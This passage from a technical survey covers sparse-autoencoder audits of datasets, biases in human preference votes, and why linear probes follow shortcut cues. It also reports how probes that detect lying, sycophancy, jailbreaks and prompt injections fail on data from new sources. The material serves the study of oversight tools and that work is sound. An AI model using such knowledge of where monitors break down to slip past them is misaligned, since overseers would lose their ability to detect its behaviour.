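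The researchers also trained three classifiers on the original labels: a raw-activation probe, an SAE probe with 128 features, and a classifier that used only the single feature. Measured against the language models' vote, all three were about as accurate as the original labels. On sentences where the vote and the label disagreed, the single-feature classifier did best and the raw-activation probe did considerably worse than the other two. A classifier with one input has little room to learn individual labeling mistakes. But since overall accuracy was similar, the single-feature classifier must have done worse than the others on sentences where the vote and the label agreed.

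The raw-activation probe led to the same diagnosis here too. It classified some sentences as ungrammatical that were labeled grammatical, and where it was most confident, it was usually right. The sentence about tobacco was in the top five for both methods.

### What features add to an ordinary probe

Despite these results, Kantamneni and colleagues give a reason to train an SAE to audit a dataset. A raw-activation probe gives each token one score, so its highest-scoring tokens reveal one broad pattern, whereas an SAE probe splits the signal into several features that a person can examine separately. If the AI texts had differed from the human ones in punctuation, length and vocabulary, the raw-activation probe's top tokens might have shown only the punctuation difference. Another practical advantage is that public collections already include descriptions of many SAE features, although the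 table above shows how far to trust them.

The punctuation and grammar cases don't test this reply well, because one pattern dominated in each. The researchers also found both faults through features first and tried the raw-activation probe afterwards, when they knew what to look for.

*Position* concedes that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argues that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. The accuracy comparisons are consistent with this, since SAE probes mostly did worse at detecting a concept chosen in advance. The two audits support the argument less well, because the ordinary probe also pointed to the unexpected fault in each. Larger searches, in which a dataset may contain dozens of differences, provide better evidence.

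### Biases in human preference votes

Developers train chat models partly on human votes. A person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict the choice. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues audited seven datasets of these votes. They turned each answer into an embedding, a vector that summarises the text, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. For each dataset, they trained a small SAE on these differences, with 32 features, about four of them active per pair. They used a language model to describe the features and a logistic regression to estimate how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

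In votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, the largest effect was that answers refusing the user's request won 31 percentage points less often. In the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. The votes are therefore a bad guide to which answer is safe, even if they accurately record what users liked.

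To test whether these pairs mattered, the researchers reversed the vote in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Its accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly.

A second dataset, Community Alignment, contained a bias closer to a shortcut. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to the subject was an unlikely explanation, since most of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these votes might give lower scores to answers about sustainability even when the user has asked about it.

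The SAE method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as a method that prompts a language model to propose the principles behind the votes. These included the preference against refusals, which the prompting method missed. But a different method, which prompts a language model and clusters its outputs, had also found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety.

### A phrase that a model learned from its training data

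Jiang and colleagues looked for biases without any labels, by searching for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would predict. If features i and j fire on shares pᵢ and pⱼ of the documents, and both fire on a share pᵢⱼ, their score is

NPMI = log(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢpⱼ)) / (−log pᵢⱼ)

Normalised pointwise mutual information is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always fire together. If two features each fire on 2 percent of documents and fire together on 1 percent, they score 0.70. The researchers kept pairs with high scores and dissimilar descriptions, which removed obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

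The researchers tested the method by adding ten texts with planted correlations to 990 ordinary ones. The planted texts included Croatian writing full of emojis and explanations of baseball rules in slang. The SAE method recovered the correlations. A language model given the same texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

They then examined 10,000 of the examples used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open language model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts correlated with a feature for hope in the answers. The correlated examples were maths problems whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu's developers had given to the model that wrote the training data. A language model searching the same data did not find this correlation.

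The researchers also checked whether Tulu 3 had learned the pattern. They wrote new prompts that varied five properties, such as whether the problem had several parts and whether it involved a character. Tulu 3 produced the phrase, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another model tuned from the same base, never did. Multi-part problems with a character sometimes triggered it even when they were about programming. Unlike the other audits of text, this one traced an accidental pattern in the data to the behaviour of a model trained on it.

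### Features against hypotheses written by language models

An alternative to using features is to show a language model examples from both classes and ask how they differ. Jiang and colleagues compared this approach with SAE features on answers from different chatbots. A judge model counted how often each proposed property occurred, and the properties found through features differed more in frequency on average. The language-model approach cost two to eight times as much. It also proposed broader properties, such as "flawed reasoning", while the features led to narrower ones, such as asking a clarifying question.

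Movva, Peng and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). Their method trains an SAE on text embeddings, uses an L1 penalty to select the features that predict a label, and has a language model describe each one. The tasks were to predict which headlines attract clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gives, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per task, and a language model checked them on new texts.

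| Method | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Cost on the Congress data | Time on the Congress data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam (language model guided by a trained network) | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic (groups texts by topic) | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC (language model prompted with examples) | 20 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

NLParam and HypoGeniC are slow because a language model has to check every proposed hypothesis against every training text. An SAE needs little compute to produce all its features in one pass, so the language model only has to describe and check the few that predict the label. The SAE method's developers ran this comparison themselves, but they allowed each of the other methods up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own.

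The SAE method also captured information that word counts missed. A classifier based on 300 phrases known to mark one party or the other had an AUC of 0.61 on the speeches. Adding 33 hypotheses from SAE features raised it to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant alongside the phrases. The hypotheses can also be easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats, and the matching hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies.

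A hypothesis can fail because the feature doesn't predict the label or because the description doesn't match the feature. Movva, Peng and colleagues proved a bound that connects the two. For labels of 0 and 1, let the separation S be the difference between the share of positive texts where a feature fires and the share where it doesn't. Let S′ be the same difference for the property named in the description. Then

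|S′ − S| ≤ (1 − m)/q

Here m measures how well the description fits. It is the smaller of how often the property is present when the feature fires and how often the feature fires when the property is present. Similarly, q is the smaller of the share of texts without the property and the share on which the feature doesn't fire. Suppose S is 0.40, m is 0.8, and the feature and the property each occur in 10 percent of texts. The bound is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so the named property must separate the classes by at least 0.18. With a poor description the bound guarantees nothing, which is why the case of the human and AI texts required counting final tokens.

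None of these comparisons shows whether a significant hypothesis is a shortcut. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) brings the method closer to doing so by pointing out that the selection step can use any statistical model, so a researcher can control for a suspected cue while choosing features. Language models that grade other models' answers also have biases, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares several ways of extracting the concepts behind them. The SAE-based methods found substantially more interpretable concepts than the alternatives.

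### Comparing collections of images

Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to photographs in *LatentDiff*. They built pairs of image collections that differ in only a small share of their images, typically about 5 percent. For example, both collections might show dogs, but dogs with surfboards appear only in one and dogs with motorcycles only in the other. Their method uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the full distribution of each feature's values in the two collections, and the difference in means to determine which collection has more of the feature.

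Each method's score measures how close its description was to the true difference in a text-embedding space, where 1 is a perfect match. The SAE method averaged 0.548. VisDiff, which captions the images and has a language model compare the captions, averaged 0.298. VisDiff also tended to do worse as the differing images became rarer, while the SAE method showed almost no such trend.

An SAE can only reveal differences for which it has features. To find others, Flora and colleagues train a classifier on the original embeddings to tell the two collections apart. They select the images it scores as most typical of each collection, usually fewer than ten, and have a language model summarise their captions. This closely resembles running a raw-activation probe over ordinary text and reading what scores highest. Flora and colleagues combine the suggestions from both methods, so that each can catch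 differences the other misses.

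## Why a probe follows one cue and ignores another

When two cues predict the label equally well in the training data, the one a probe relies on depends on the scale of the inputs that carry each cue and on the penalty on the probe's weights. These factors can easily favor the wrong cue. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

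### Two inputs that predict equally well

Suppose a probe has two inputs, a core input and a shortcut input. The core input represents the property that the label describes, and equals +1 on positive examples and −1 on negative ones. The shortcut input equals +γ on positive examples and −γ on negative ones. Either input alone is enough to classify the whole training set correctly, but if γ is 5, the shortcut input varies five times as much as the core input.

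Any weights with w_core + γw_short = 1 give every positive example a score of 1 and every negative example a score of −1. There are infinitely many such pairs, and they form a straight line. An L2 penalty selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is the point on the line closest to the origin. That point lies in the direction perpendicular to the line, which is (1, γ), so

(w_core, w_short) = (1, γ)/(1 + γ²)

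With γ = 5, the weights are 1/26 for the other cue and 5/26 for the shortcut. The shortcut is also five times as large, so it contributes 25/26 of every score.

A conflicting example with a core input of +1 and a shortcut input of −5 scores 1/26 − 25/26 ≈ −0.92. The probe therefore classifies it as negative, with a score close to the −1 of a real negative. In general, a conflicting example with a core input of +1 and a shortcut input of −γ scores (1 − γ²)/(1 + γ²), so the larger input determines the sign, and the score is zero only when γ = 1. Changing the strength of the L2 penalty does not help, because it rescales the weights without changing their direction.

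Both inputs have an AUC of 1, so measures of class shift that ignore scale cannot predict which one the probe will follow. The difference in means is 10 for the shortcut and 2 for the core input, which predicts that the probe will follow the shortcut.

### What an L1 penalty leaves out

A score of 1 adds 1 to the L1 penalty if it comes from the core input, but only 1/5 if it comes from the shortcut. The probe with the smallest penalty therefore uses only the shortcut and gives the core input a weight of exactly zero. Even when the scales barely differ (γ = 1.01), the L1 probe drops the core input, while an L2 probe weights the two inputs almost equally and gives the conflicting example a score of about −0.01.

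A probe can assign zero weight to a feature that separates the classes perfectly, so someone who reads only the nonzero weights might conclude that the SAE has no feature for the concept.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, show how arbitrary an L1 probe's selection can be. They trained L1 probes on the neurons of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, to distinguish questions it always answered correctly from questions it always got wrong. Across three sets of questions, the probes selected a total of 22 neurons out of 348,160. Of these 22, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. The researchers then refitted the probes with an L2 penalty and took the same number of neurons with the largest weights. These included at most a quarter of the L1 selection, and for one set of questions they included none of it.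 The L1 probes still detected wrong answers, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.97, so the selected neurons were useful, but other neurons could have been used instead.

The two penalties also differ when several inputs carry the same cue. Suppose 25 inputs carry the shortcut at ±1, the same size as the core input. An L2 probe gives all 26 inputs equal weight, and the conflicting example scores (1 − 25)/26, the same as with one shortcut input five times as large. Under L1, the copies give the shortcut no advantage. This matters for SAE probes because a cue such as language can shift the activations of many features by a modest amount each.

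### High-variance directions

Real probes have hundreds or thousands of inputs, which vary together in complicated ways. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, extend the argument to this case. They describe the data by its principal directions, along which the inputs vary without correlation. Let λ_k be the variance along direction k, and let v_k be how much the probe's score changes when an example moves one standard deviation in that direction. The L2 penalty is then proportional to

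‖w‖² = Σ v_k²/λ_k

For the same influence on the score, a probe's L2 penalty is 25 times smaller along a direction with variance 25 than along one with variance 1. A probe can therefore use a cue that changes the inputs a lot while adding little to the penalty.

A probe can follow a shortcut even when some training examples contradict it. In the two-input example, a single conflicting example would force a probe that fits every label to use the core input. With many more inputs, the probe can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the exceptions. Suppose each example also has its own random noise, of length 20, spread over thousands of other inputs. Memorising an exception means raising its score from −1 to 1, which adds about (2/20)² = 0.01 to the squared length of the weights. Using the shortcut adds (1/5)² = 0.04, so the total with 20 exceptions is about 0.24, compared with 1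 for using the core input alone. The probe that fits every label with the smallest weights uses both cues, but it still follows the shortcut on new conflicting examples, with an average score of about −0.6. With 100 exceptions, the two cues contribute almost equally to the score.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also found that probes do worse when few examples break the correlation between two concepts. Supervised probes recovered known concepts far better than the other methods tested, but their performance dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. For two balanced yes-or-no concepts, a correlation of 0.9 means they match on 95 percent of examples, as bird and background do in Waterbirds.

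A cue's scale matters less when the data determine the weights more fully. Hermann and colleagues generated examples from two overlapping cues and enlarged the shortcut by factors of up to 64. The core cue alone gave the right label 90 percent of the time. Linear models stayed close to the statistically best use of the two cues, because a smaller weight can offset a larger input. Models with a single hidden layer of non-linear units relied too heavily on the larger cue. Scale usually matters more for a linear probe with thousands of inputs, because many sets of weights fit its training data equally well.

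### Whitening the inputs

Whitening rotates and rescales the inputs so that every direction has variance 1 and no two inputs correlate. The penalty becomes Σ v_k², so high-variance directions lose their advantage. Whitening doesn't require knowing the shortcut or adding labels.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on 1,000 simulated examples. The shortcut was five times as large as the core input and agreed with the label in 90 percent of the examples. On test data where the shortcut no longer predicted the label, an ordinary probe did poorly once it had many noise inputs. The whitened probe was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise inputs than examples, and it still did much better than the ordinary probe when there were more.

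They also prove what a whitened probe's weights approach when the sample is large and there are more noise inputs than examples. With the simulation's settings, the core input contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the shortcut about 0.02, however large γ is. But as the agreement between shortcut and label approaches 100 percent, both contributions approach 0.5. Whitening removes the shortcut's advantage but doesn't give the core input one, so the probe needs examples where the shortcut and label disagree to favor the core input. Whitening changes nothing in the original two-input example, because the inputs always vary together, leaving only one direction to rescale.

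Whitening gave mixed results on real data. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over a probe with no preprocessing. It also helped on CelebA, a set of portraits in which blond hair correlates with gender. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate and negation words correlate with contradiction, the difference was not statistically significant. Whitening may have had little to correct there, either because negation is not a high-variance cue or because it is partly legitimate evidence.

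Standardising, the more common step, rescales each input to variance 1 but leaves the correlations between inputs unchanged. On Waterbirds it did 23.6 points worse than whitening and about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. It can fail as in the example with 25 copies of the shortcut, where each copy already has variance 1 but the direction they share has variance 25. The effect of standardising also depends on the coordinates. It would produce a tie in the two-input example, where each cue has its own input, but in raw activations a cue is usually spread over many entries.

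Whitening can fail because it relies on variances estimated from the sample. When the number of inputs is close to the number of examples, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by it inflates noise. Plain whitening performed poorly under this condition in the simulations, so Holstege and colleagues use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts each variance before the division. Whitening every SAE feature would require a very large dataset, but whitening the 16 or 128 selected features is practical. The researcher can convert the fitted weights back to the original features, so the probe stays readable.

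The preference for high variance can also be useful. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) studies linear regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. The weight on a principal direction is its covariance with the target divided by (variance + λ/n), where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. With no penalty, a chance correlation can give a direction with tiny variance a huge weight. The paper tests this on Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people. The unpenalised probe fitted the training data best, but swapping activations between people along its direction changed the model's answer no more than making no swap. Swaps along a penalised probe's direction roughly halved the error. The penalised probe largely ignored the direction with the most variance, so variance alone did not determine its weights. The analysis does not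 cover logistic probes, but it is a reason to keep tuning the penalty after whitening, which gives low-variance directions the same variance as the rest.

### Contests between 37 cues

The experiments with Spanish code and English prose belong to a larger study from August 2026 that measured which cues probes follow. The researchers chose 37 cues, including language, capital letters, emotional tone, hedging, lying and a single planted word. For 663 of the 666 possible pairs, they could build texts with all four combinations of the two cues. A language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and a second model checked that each passage had the intended properties.

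The researchers trained each classifier on two of the four combinations, such as Spanish code versus English prose, then tested it on the other two to see which cue it had learned. They also trained on the reverse pairing, English code versus Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 training runs. In the main experiments, they used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and compared full fine-tuning with linear probes on the model's activations averaged over the passage.

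They measured the margin of each contest in log-odds, where a margin of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of the winning cue's label. They then assigned every cue one number, its strength, so that the margin between cues A and B is approximately

margin ≈ S_A − S_B

Chess ratings work the same way. To test the method, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicted the winner of the missing one. The predictions were correct for 96.5 percent of pairs with probes and 92.4 percent with fine-tuning.

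Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits throughout a text) were among the strongest cues. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Making a losing cue more intense, such as by making every sentence an outrageous lie, moved the probe's margin by only 0.22 on average, compared with margins of 5 to 20 in clear contests. Only one of the 663 probe contests changed winner. A probe meant to detect lying is therefore likely to learn almost any other cue that accompanies lying in its training data.

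The ranking for probes was almost the same in four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but it changed more between layers. Language was strong in the early and late layers and much weaker in the middle, while arguing for a thesis showed the opposite pattern. The choice of layer can therefore change which cue a probe follows. Lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom at every depth.

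The strength of a cue for a probe was, to a good approximation, how far it moved the average activation. A short calculation shows why. Measure activations from the centre of the data, and suppose code moves them by a vector a and prose by −a, while Spanish moves them by b and English by −b. The average for Spanish code is a + b and the average for English prose is −a − b. A strongly penalised probe points roughly along the difference between the class means, which is the direction a + b. English code sits at a − b, so its score is proportional to

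(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The cue with the longer vector wins. The two-input example is the special case in which the lengths are 1 and γ.

Adding conflicting examples to the training data helped, and their number mattered rather than their share of the data, as would be expected if each additional exception makes memorisation harder. The researchers also tried adding a whole third combination, labelled by the weaker cue. The classifier then handled the fourth combination correctly in 69 percent of cases. This method failed systematically when the cues differed in strength by more than about 12.7, mostly for behaviours such as lying.

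### Fine-tuned models follow different cues

Average activations predicted the outcome of fine-tuning much less well. The probe and fine-tuning rankings correlated at 0.63 and differed most on marks such as a planted word or a fixed closing sentence. These marks barely change an average over the whole passage, but the model learned them easily during fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning lets the model attend to a single informative token, though they could not confirm this. The activation difference at the final token, just before the model answers, was a better predictor and correlated at 0.85 with fine-tuning strength.

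Naming the intended cue in the prompt also moved most fine-tuned classifiers towards it but hardly affected the probes. How the cues were paired could matter too. After training to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones, the model classified by mood, but after training to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones, it classified by confidence. Assigning each cue a single fixed strength can't explain this result. When two cues were about equally strong, around 40 percent of fine-tuning runs learned neither and gave nearly every text the same answer.

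A large class shift is therefore good evidence of what a probe will rely on, but weak evidence of what a fine-tuned model will rely on. If an audit finds that features for Spanish have the largest shifts in a dataset, a probe trained on that dataset will probably use language, but a fine-tuned model might instead use a phrase that occurs once per text and barely changes the averages. The study's probes used raw activations, but the calculation applies to any inputs, including SAE features. For features, the squared length of a cue's vector is the sum of the squared mean differences it causes, so many small shifts can outweigh one large one. Keeping only the k features with the largest mean differences makes a probe favor strong cues even more, because a weak cue may have no feature among those k.

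AI tools ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail, although spot checks reproduced the main numbers. The researcher who wrote up the work thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80 percent, and worries most about how the passages were generated. The finding about probes is safer than the findings about fine-tuning because the calculation independently predicts only the former.

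### The angle between label and shortcut directions

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a warning sign for fine-tuned models. One probe predicts the label from the model's activations, with weights w_label, and another predicts the shortcut cue, with weights w_short. The measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

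|w_label · w_short| / (‖w_label‖ ‖w_short‖)

The alignment between the two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. The idea is that a cue in the activations can mislead the probe when the directions align.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. In one experiment, 99 percent of the training sentences carried a capitalisation shortcut, with negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Accuracy on ordinary sentences was 49.0 percent for Llama and 60.2 percent for Gemma, compared with 93.2 and 91.8 percent without the shortcut. In another experiment, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Gemma's accuracy fell only to 84.2 percent, even though a probe could detect the prefix from the activations almost perfectly.

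In further runs with more training data, the final cosine was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma with capitals, and below 0.01 for both with prefixes. Even 0.28 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees, so the capitals shortcut is aligned only in comparison with the prefix shortcut. Singh then penalized the alignment during training. Accuracy on data without the shortcut rose by 10 points with capitals, and also in a sentence-pair task where the shortcut was the number of shared words. It did not improve with prefixes.

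These numbers need replication. The four reported gains, from two models on two tasks, are all exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The paper also plots the cosine for prefixes during Llama's training at between 0.09 and 0.15, far above the final value in the text and about the same as for shared words. The plotted and final values may come from different layers or runs, but if the plotted values are right, the cosine would not distinguish the case where the penalty helped from the case where it didn't. A low cosine also doesn't rule out that a model relies on a shortcut. In the runs with less data, Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower without the prefix shortcut than with it, twice the gap for shared words.

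The angle also depends on the scale of the inputs. In the two-input example, the cosine between the L2 probe and the shortcut direction is 5/√26, or 0.98, and standardising the inputs lowers it to 0.71. If cue and label agree on every example, the cue probe and the label probe train on identical labels, so the cosine is 1 whatever the model has learned. Singh avoids this by fitting both probes on a separate balanced set. Accuracy on examples where cue and label disagree, if any are available, is easier to interpret than an angle.

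## Testing the probe on data from other sources

A random split puts a dataset's shortcut in both the training and test sets, so a probe that relies on it still scores well. Data from another source may not contain the same shortcut. For example, if every harmless prompt in a collection is an email and no malicious prompt is, a probe that only recognises emails will misclassify malicious emails and harmless questions from other sources.

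### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Many benchmarks combine several datasets, so a researcher can often test a probe on other sources without collecting new data. The researcher trains the probe on all but one of the datasets, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until each dataset has been the test set once. The difference between the score on these held-out datasets and the ordinary cross-validation score shows how much of the probe's performance fails to transfer.

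*Beyond the Fold* (2026), which applies leave-one-dataset-out testing to facial expressions, requires that nothing from the left-out dataset, not even summary statistics, influence training or the choice of settings. For an SAE probe, this rule covers the choice of both features and cut-off. Feature selection is restricted in the same way in ordinary cross-validation.

Closely related datasets should be held out together. In a study of malicious prompts, Fomin merged Gandalf, a set of 114 prompts, into a larger set called Mosscap. Both contain attempts to make a model reveal a password and give the model the same standing instructions, so holding out only one would test the probe on a format already in its training data.

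### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, password extraction, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes, such as an email. The harmless ones include business emails and everyday requests. Of the 17 datasets left after the merger, six had only malicious prompts, five had only harmless ones, and six had both, so recognising the source was enough to know the label in 11 of them.

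The main probes were logistic regressions on raw activations at the end of the user's message. All four models had nearly perfect AUCs in cross-validation and much lower ones on left-out datasets:

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, left-out datasets | Gap (points of 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
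| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Results varied far more between individual datasets. On jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, the Llama probe was 94.5 percent accurate when its training data included other prompts from the same dataset, and 69.1 percent accurate when it included none. On SafeGuard, accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent. The probe caught 90.8 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8 percent of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, which hides attacks in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 98.9 percent of the attacks, and the probe on the smaller Qwen model detected none.

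Combining the scores into one AUC can distort the gap, because each left-out dataset is scored by a different probe, and a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing for two probes. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe a related problem. Leaving out positive examples lowers the share of positives in the training data, so the probe tends to give those examples lower scores when it is tested on them. When they left out one example at a time from random data, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23 instead of the expected 0.5.

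Leaving out BIPIA, a large dataset that is 95 percent malicious, lowers the malicious share of Fomin's training prompts from 47 to 39 percent. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this effect. An AUC computed within one dataset avoids both problems, and for the six datasets with both classes it ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. The best cut-off for jayavibhav would have improved its F1 score by less than a point, so the choice of cut-off doesn't explain the drop in accuracy on that dataset either.

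### SAE features on left-out datasets

On Llama, a probe on SAE features had an AUC of 0.838 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for a probe on raw activations. The SAE came from layer 27 and the raw activations from layer 31, but a raw-activation probe at layer 27 was about as accurate as the one at layer 31, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference. The SAE probe was 74.5 percent accurate overall and the raw-activation probe 81.8 percent, and BIPIA accounts for about five points of that difference.

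On Gemma, the SAE probe was more accurate than the raw-activation probe (76.2 percent versus 68.3 percent). This comparison depends on the cut-off, which Fomin fixed at 0.5. Gemma's AUC on left-out data was slightly higher than Llama's, yet its raw-activation probe was 13.5 points less accurate. A badly placed cut-off probably made the raw-activation probe much less accurate, so the SAE probe may not have ranked the prompts any better.

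### Further tests on unseen datasets

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets containing about 168,000 prompts. Their linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 on a random split and an average of 0.814 on left-out datasets. A probe that used learned attention to read the whole message did best, at 0.918. These averages cover only seven datasets, because the other 22 contain a single class and so have no AUC. One neural-network probe averaged 0.844 within datasets but had an AUC of only 0.747 on pooled scores.

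A dataset with only one class can be used to measure only the share of prompts that fall on the correct side of the cut-off. A probe that called everything harmless would score 100 percent on every harmless dataset, so these results must be read alongside results on malicious ones. They can still expose a serious failure, as when all five types of probe labelled at least 97 percent of the harmless conversations in the APIGen-MT dataset as malicious. Those conversations involve software tools, and two of the other datasets consist almost entirely of attacks on AI agents that use tools, so the probes may have learned to treat a tool-use format as a sign of an attack.

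*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports even larger drops for probes trained on less varied data, with one malicious and one harmless dataset per probe. Accuracy was at least 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but between 0.4 and 43.4 percent on AdvBench, which was new to the probes. A simple classifier based on word counts also scored above 95 percent on most of the original dataset pairs, so wording alone was usually enough to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

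### Weights that depend on one dataset

A drop in AUC doesn't show which features fail to transfer. To look for them, Fomin retrained the SAE probe without each dataset in turn and compared its weights. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i. The feature's retention score is

rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A score near 1 means the weight stays nearly as large whichever dataset is left out. A score near 0 means it almost vanishes when one particular dataset is left out, and a negative score means it changes sign. Fomin limits the scores to between 0 and 2, so negative values become 0.

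Suppose there are three datasets: harmless emails (A), attacks on agents that use tools (B), and chat messages of both classes (C). With invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

| Feature | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Email headers | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.8 | 0.20 |
| Tool calls | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 (from −0.50) |

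The role-play feature keeps at least 85 percent of its weight (1.7 of 2.0). The email feature keeps only 20 percent without dataset A, since little in the other data links email headers to harmless prompts. The tool feature counts towards "malicious" only because of dataset B, and its weight changes sign when that dataset is removed.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. For the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, Fomin also computed the firing ratio (malicious to harmless):

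| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Retention 0.5 or less (shortcut) | 8 | 6 |
| Retention above 0.5 (stable) | 13 | 23 |

By this definition, 14 of the 50 features are shortcuts. Six of the 14 fire much more often on malicious prompts, so someone who checked only firing ratios would have accepted them. One of these six kept 3 percent of its weight without jayavibhav. For Gemma, 22 of the top 50 features are shortcuts.

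These counts depend heavily on the cut-offs. The share of shortcuts on Llama is 14 percent with a retention cut-off of 0.3 and 56 percent with 0.7. If the firing ratio had to be at least 2, only one of the 14 shortcuts would pass instead of six. A low firing ratio doesn't always mean a weak class shift, because three of the eight features in the top left cell fire more often on harmless prompts and may be good evidence for that class.

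A feature that detects a real kind of attack can also have low retention if nearly all examples of that attack come from one source. Fomin traces six of the shortcuts to Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts. A feature that detects requests for a password would therefore lose most of its weight without Mosscap.

Correlated features can also cause low retention. Suppose two features fire together on almost every malicious prompt and share a total weight of 2, split as 1.4 and 0.6. If the split reverses when one dataset is left out, the first feature's retention is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, so it counts as a shortcut even though the probe's scores barely change. Adding up the weights of closely correlated features before computing the ratio would prevent this. Retraining after removing the same number of prompts at random, instead of a whole dataset, would show how much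 the weights vary for reasons unrelated to the source.

Fomin didn't report either check but found that the weights were fairly stable overall. The retrained probes' weights had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the original weights. Features with high retention also had larger class differences (an average Cohen's d of 0.48, against 0.31 for the shortcuts) and fired more evenly across the malicious datasets. The score therefore seems to identify features tied to particular sources, but it can't distinguish them from features for an attack found in only one dataset.

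### Classifiers that name the source

A probe can use a prompt's source only if the activations encode it. To test whether they do, Fomin trained a logistic regression on SAE features to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for always guessing the largest of the 18 datasets. Logistic regression on raw activations from the same layer was right 86.4 percent of the time.

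Sources can be recognisable even when their contents are similar. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, fine-tuned a small language model to tell apart three collections of web pages drawn from the same web archive and filtered in similar ways. The classifier was 74.8 percent accurate, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. In telling apart two of the collections, it was 88 percent accurate, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63 percent.

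To find out which features of the text the classifier relied on, Mansour and Heckel had a language model rewrite the texts from those two collections. Accuracy fell from 87.4 to 79.5 percent when the model could reword freely, and to 66.0 percent when they also told it to avoid line breaks and lists unless needed. Formatting was therefore a large part of the difference, but vocabulary and subject matter contributed too.

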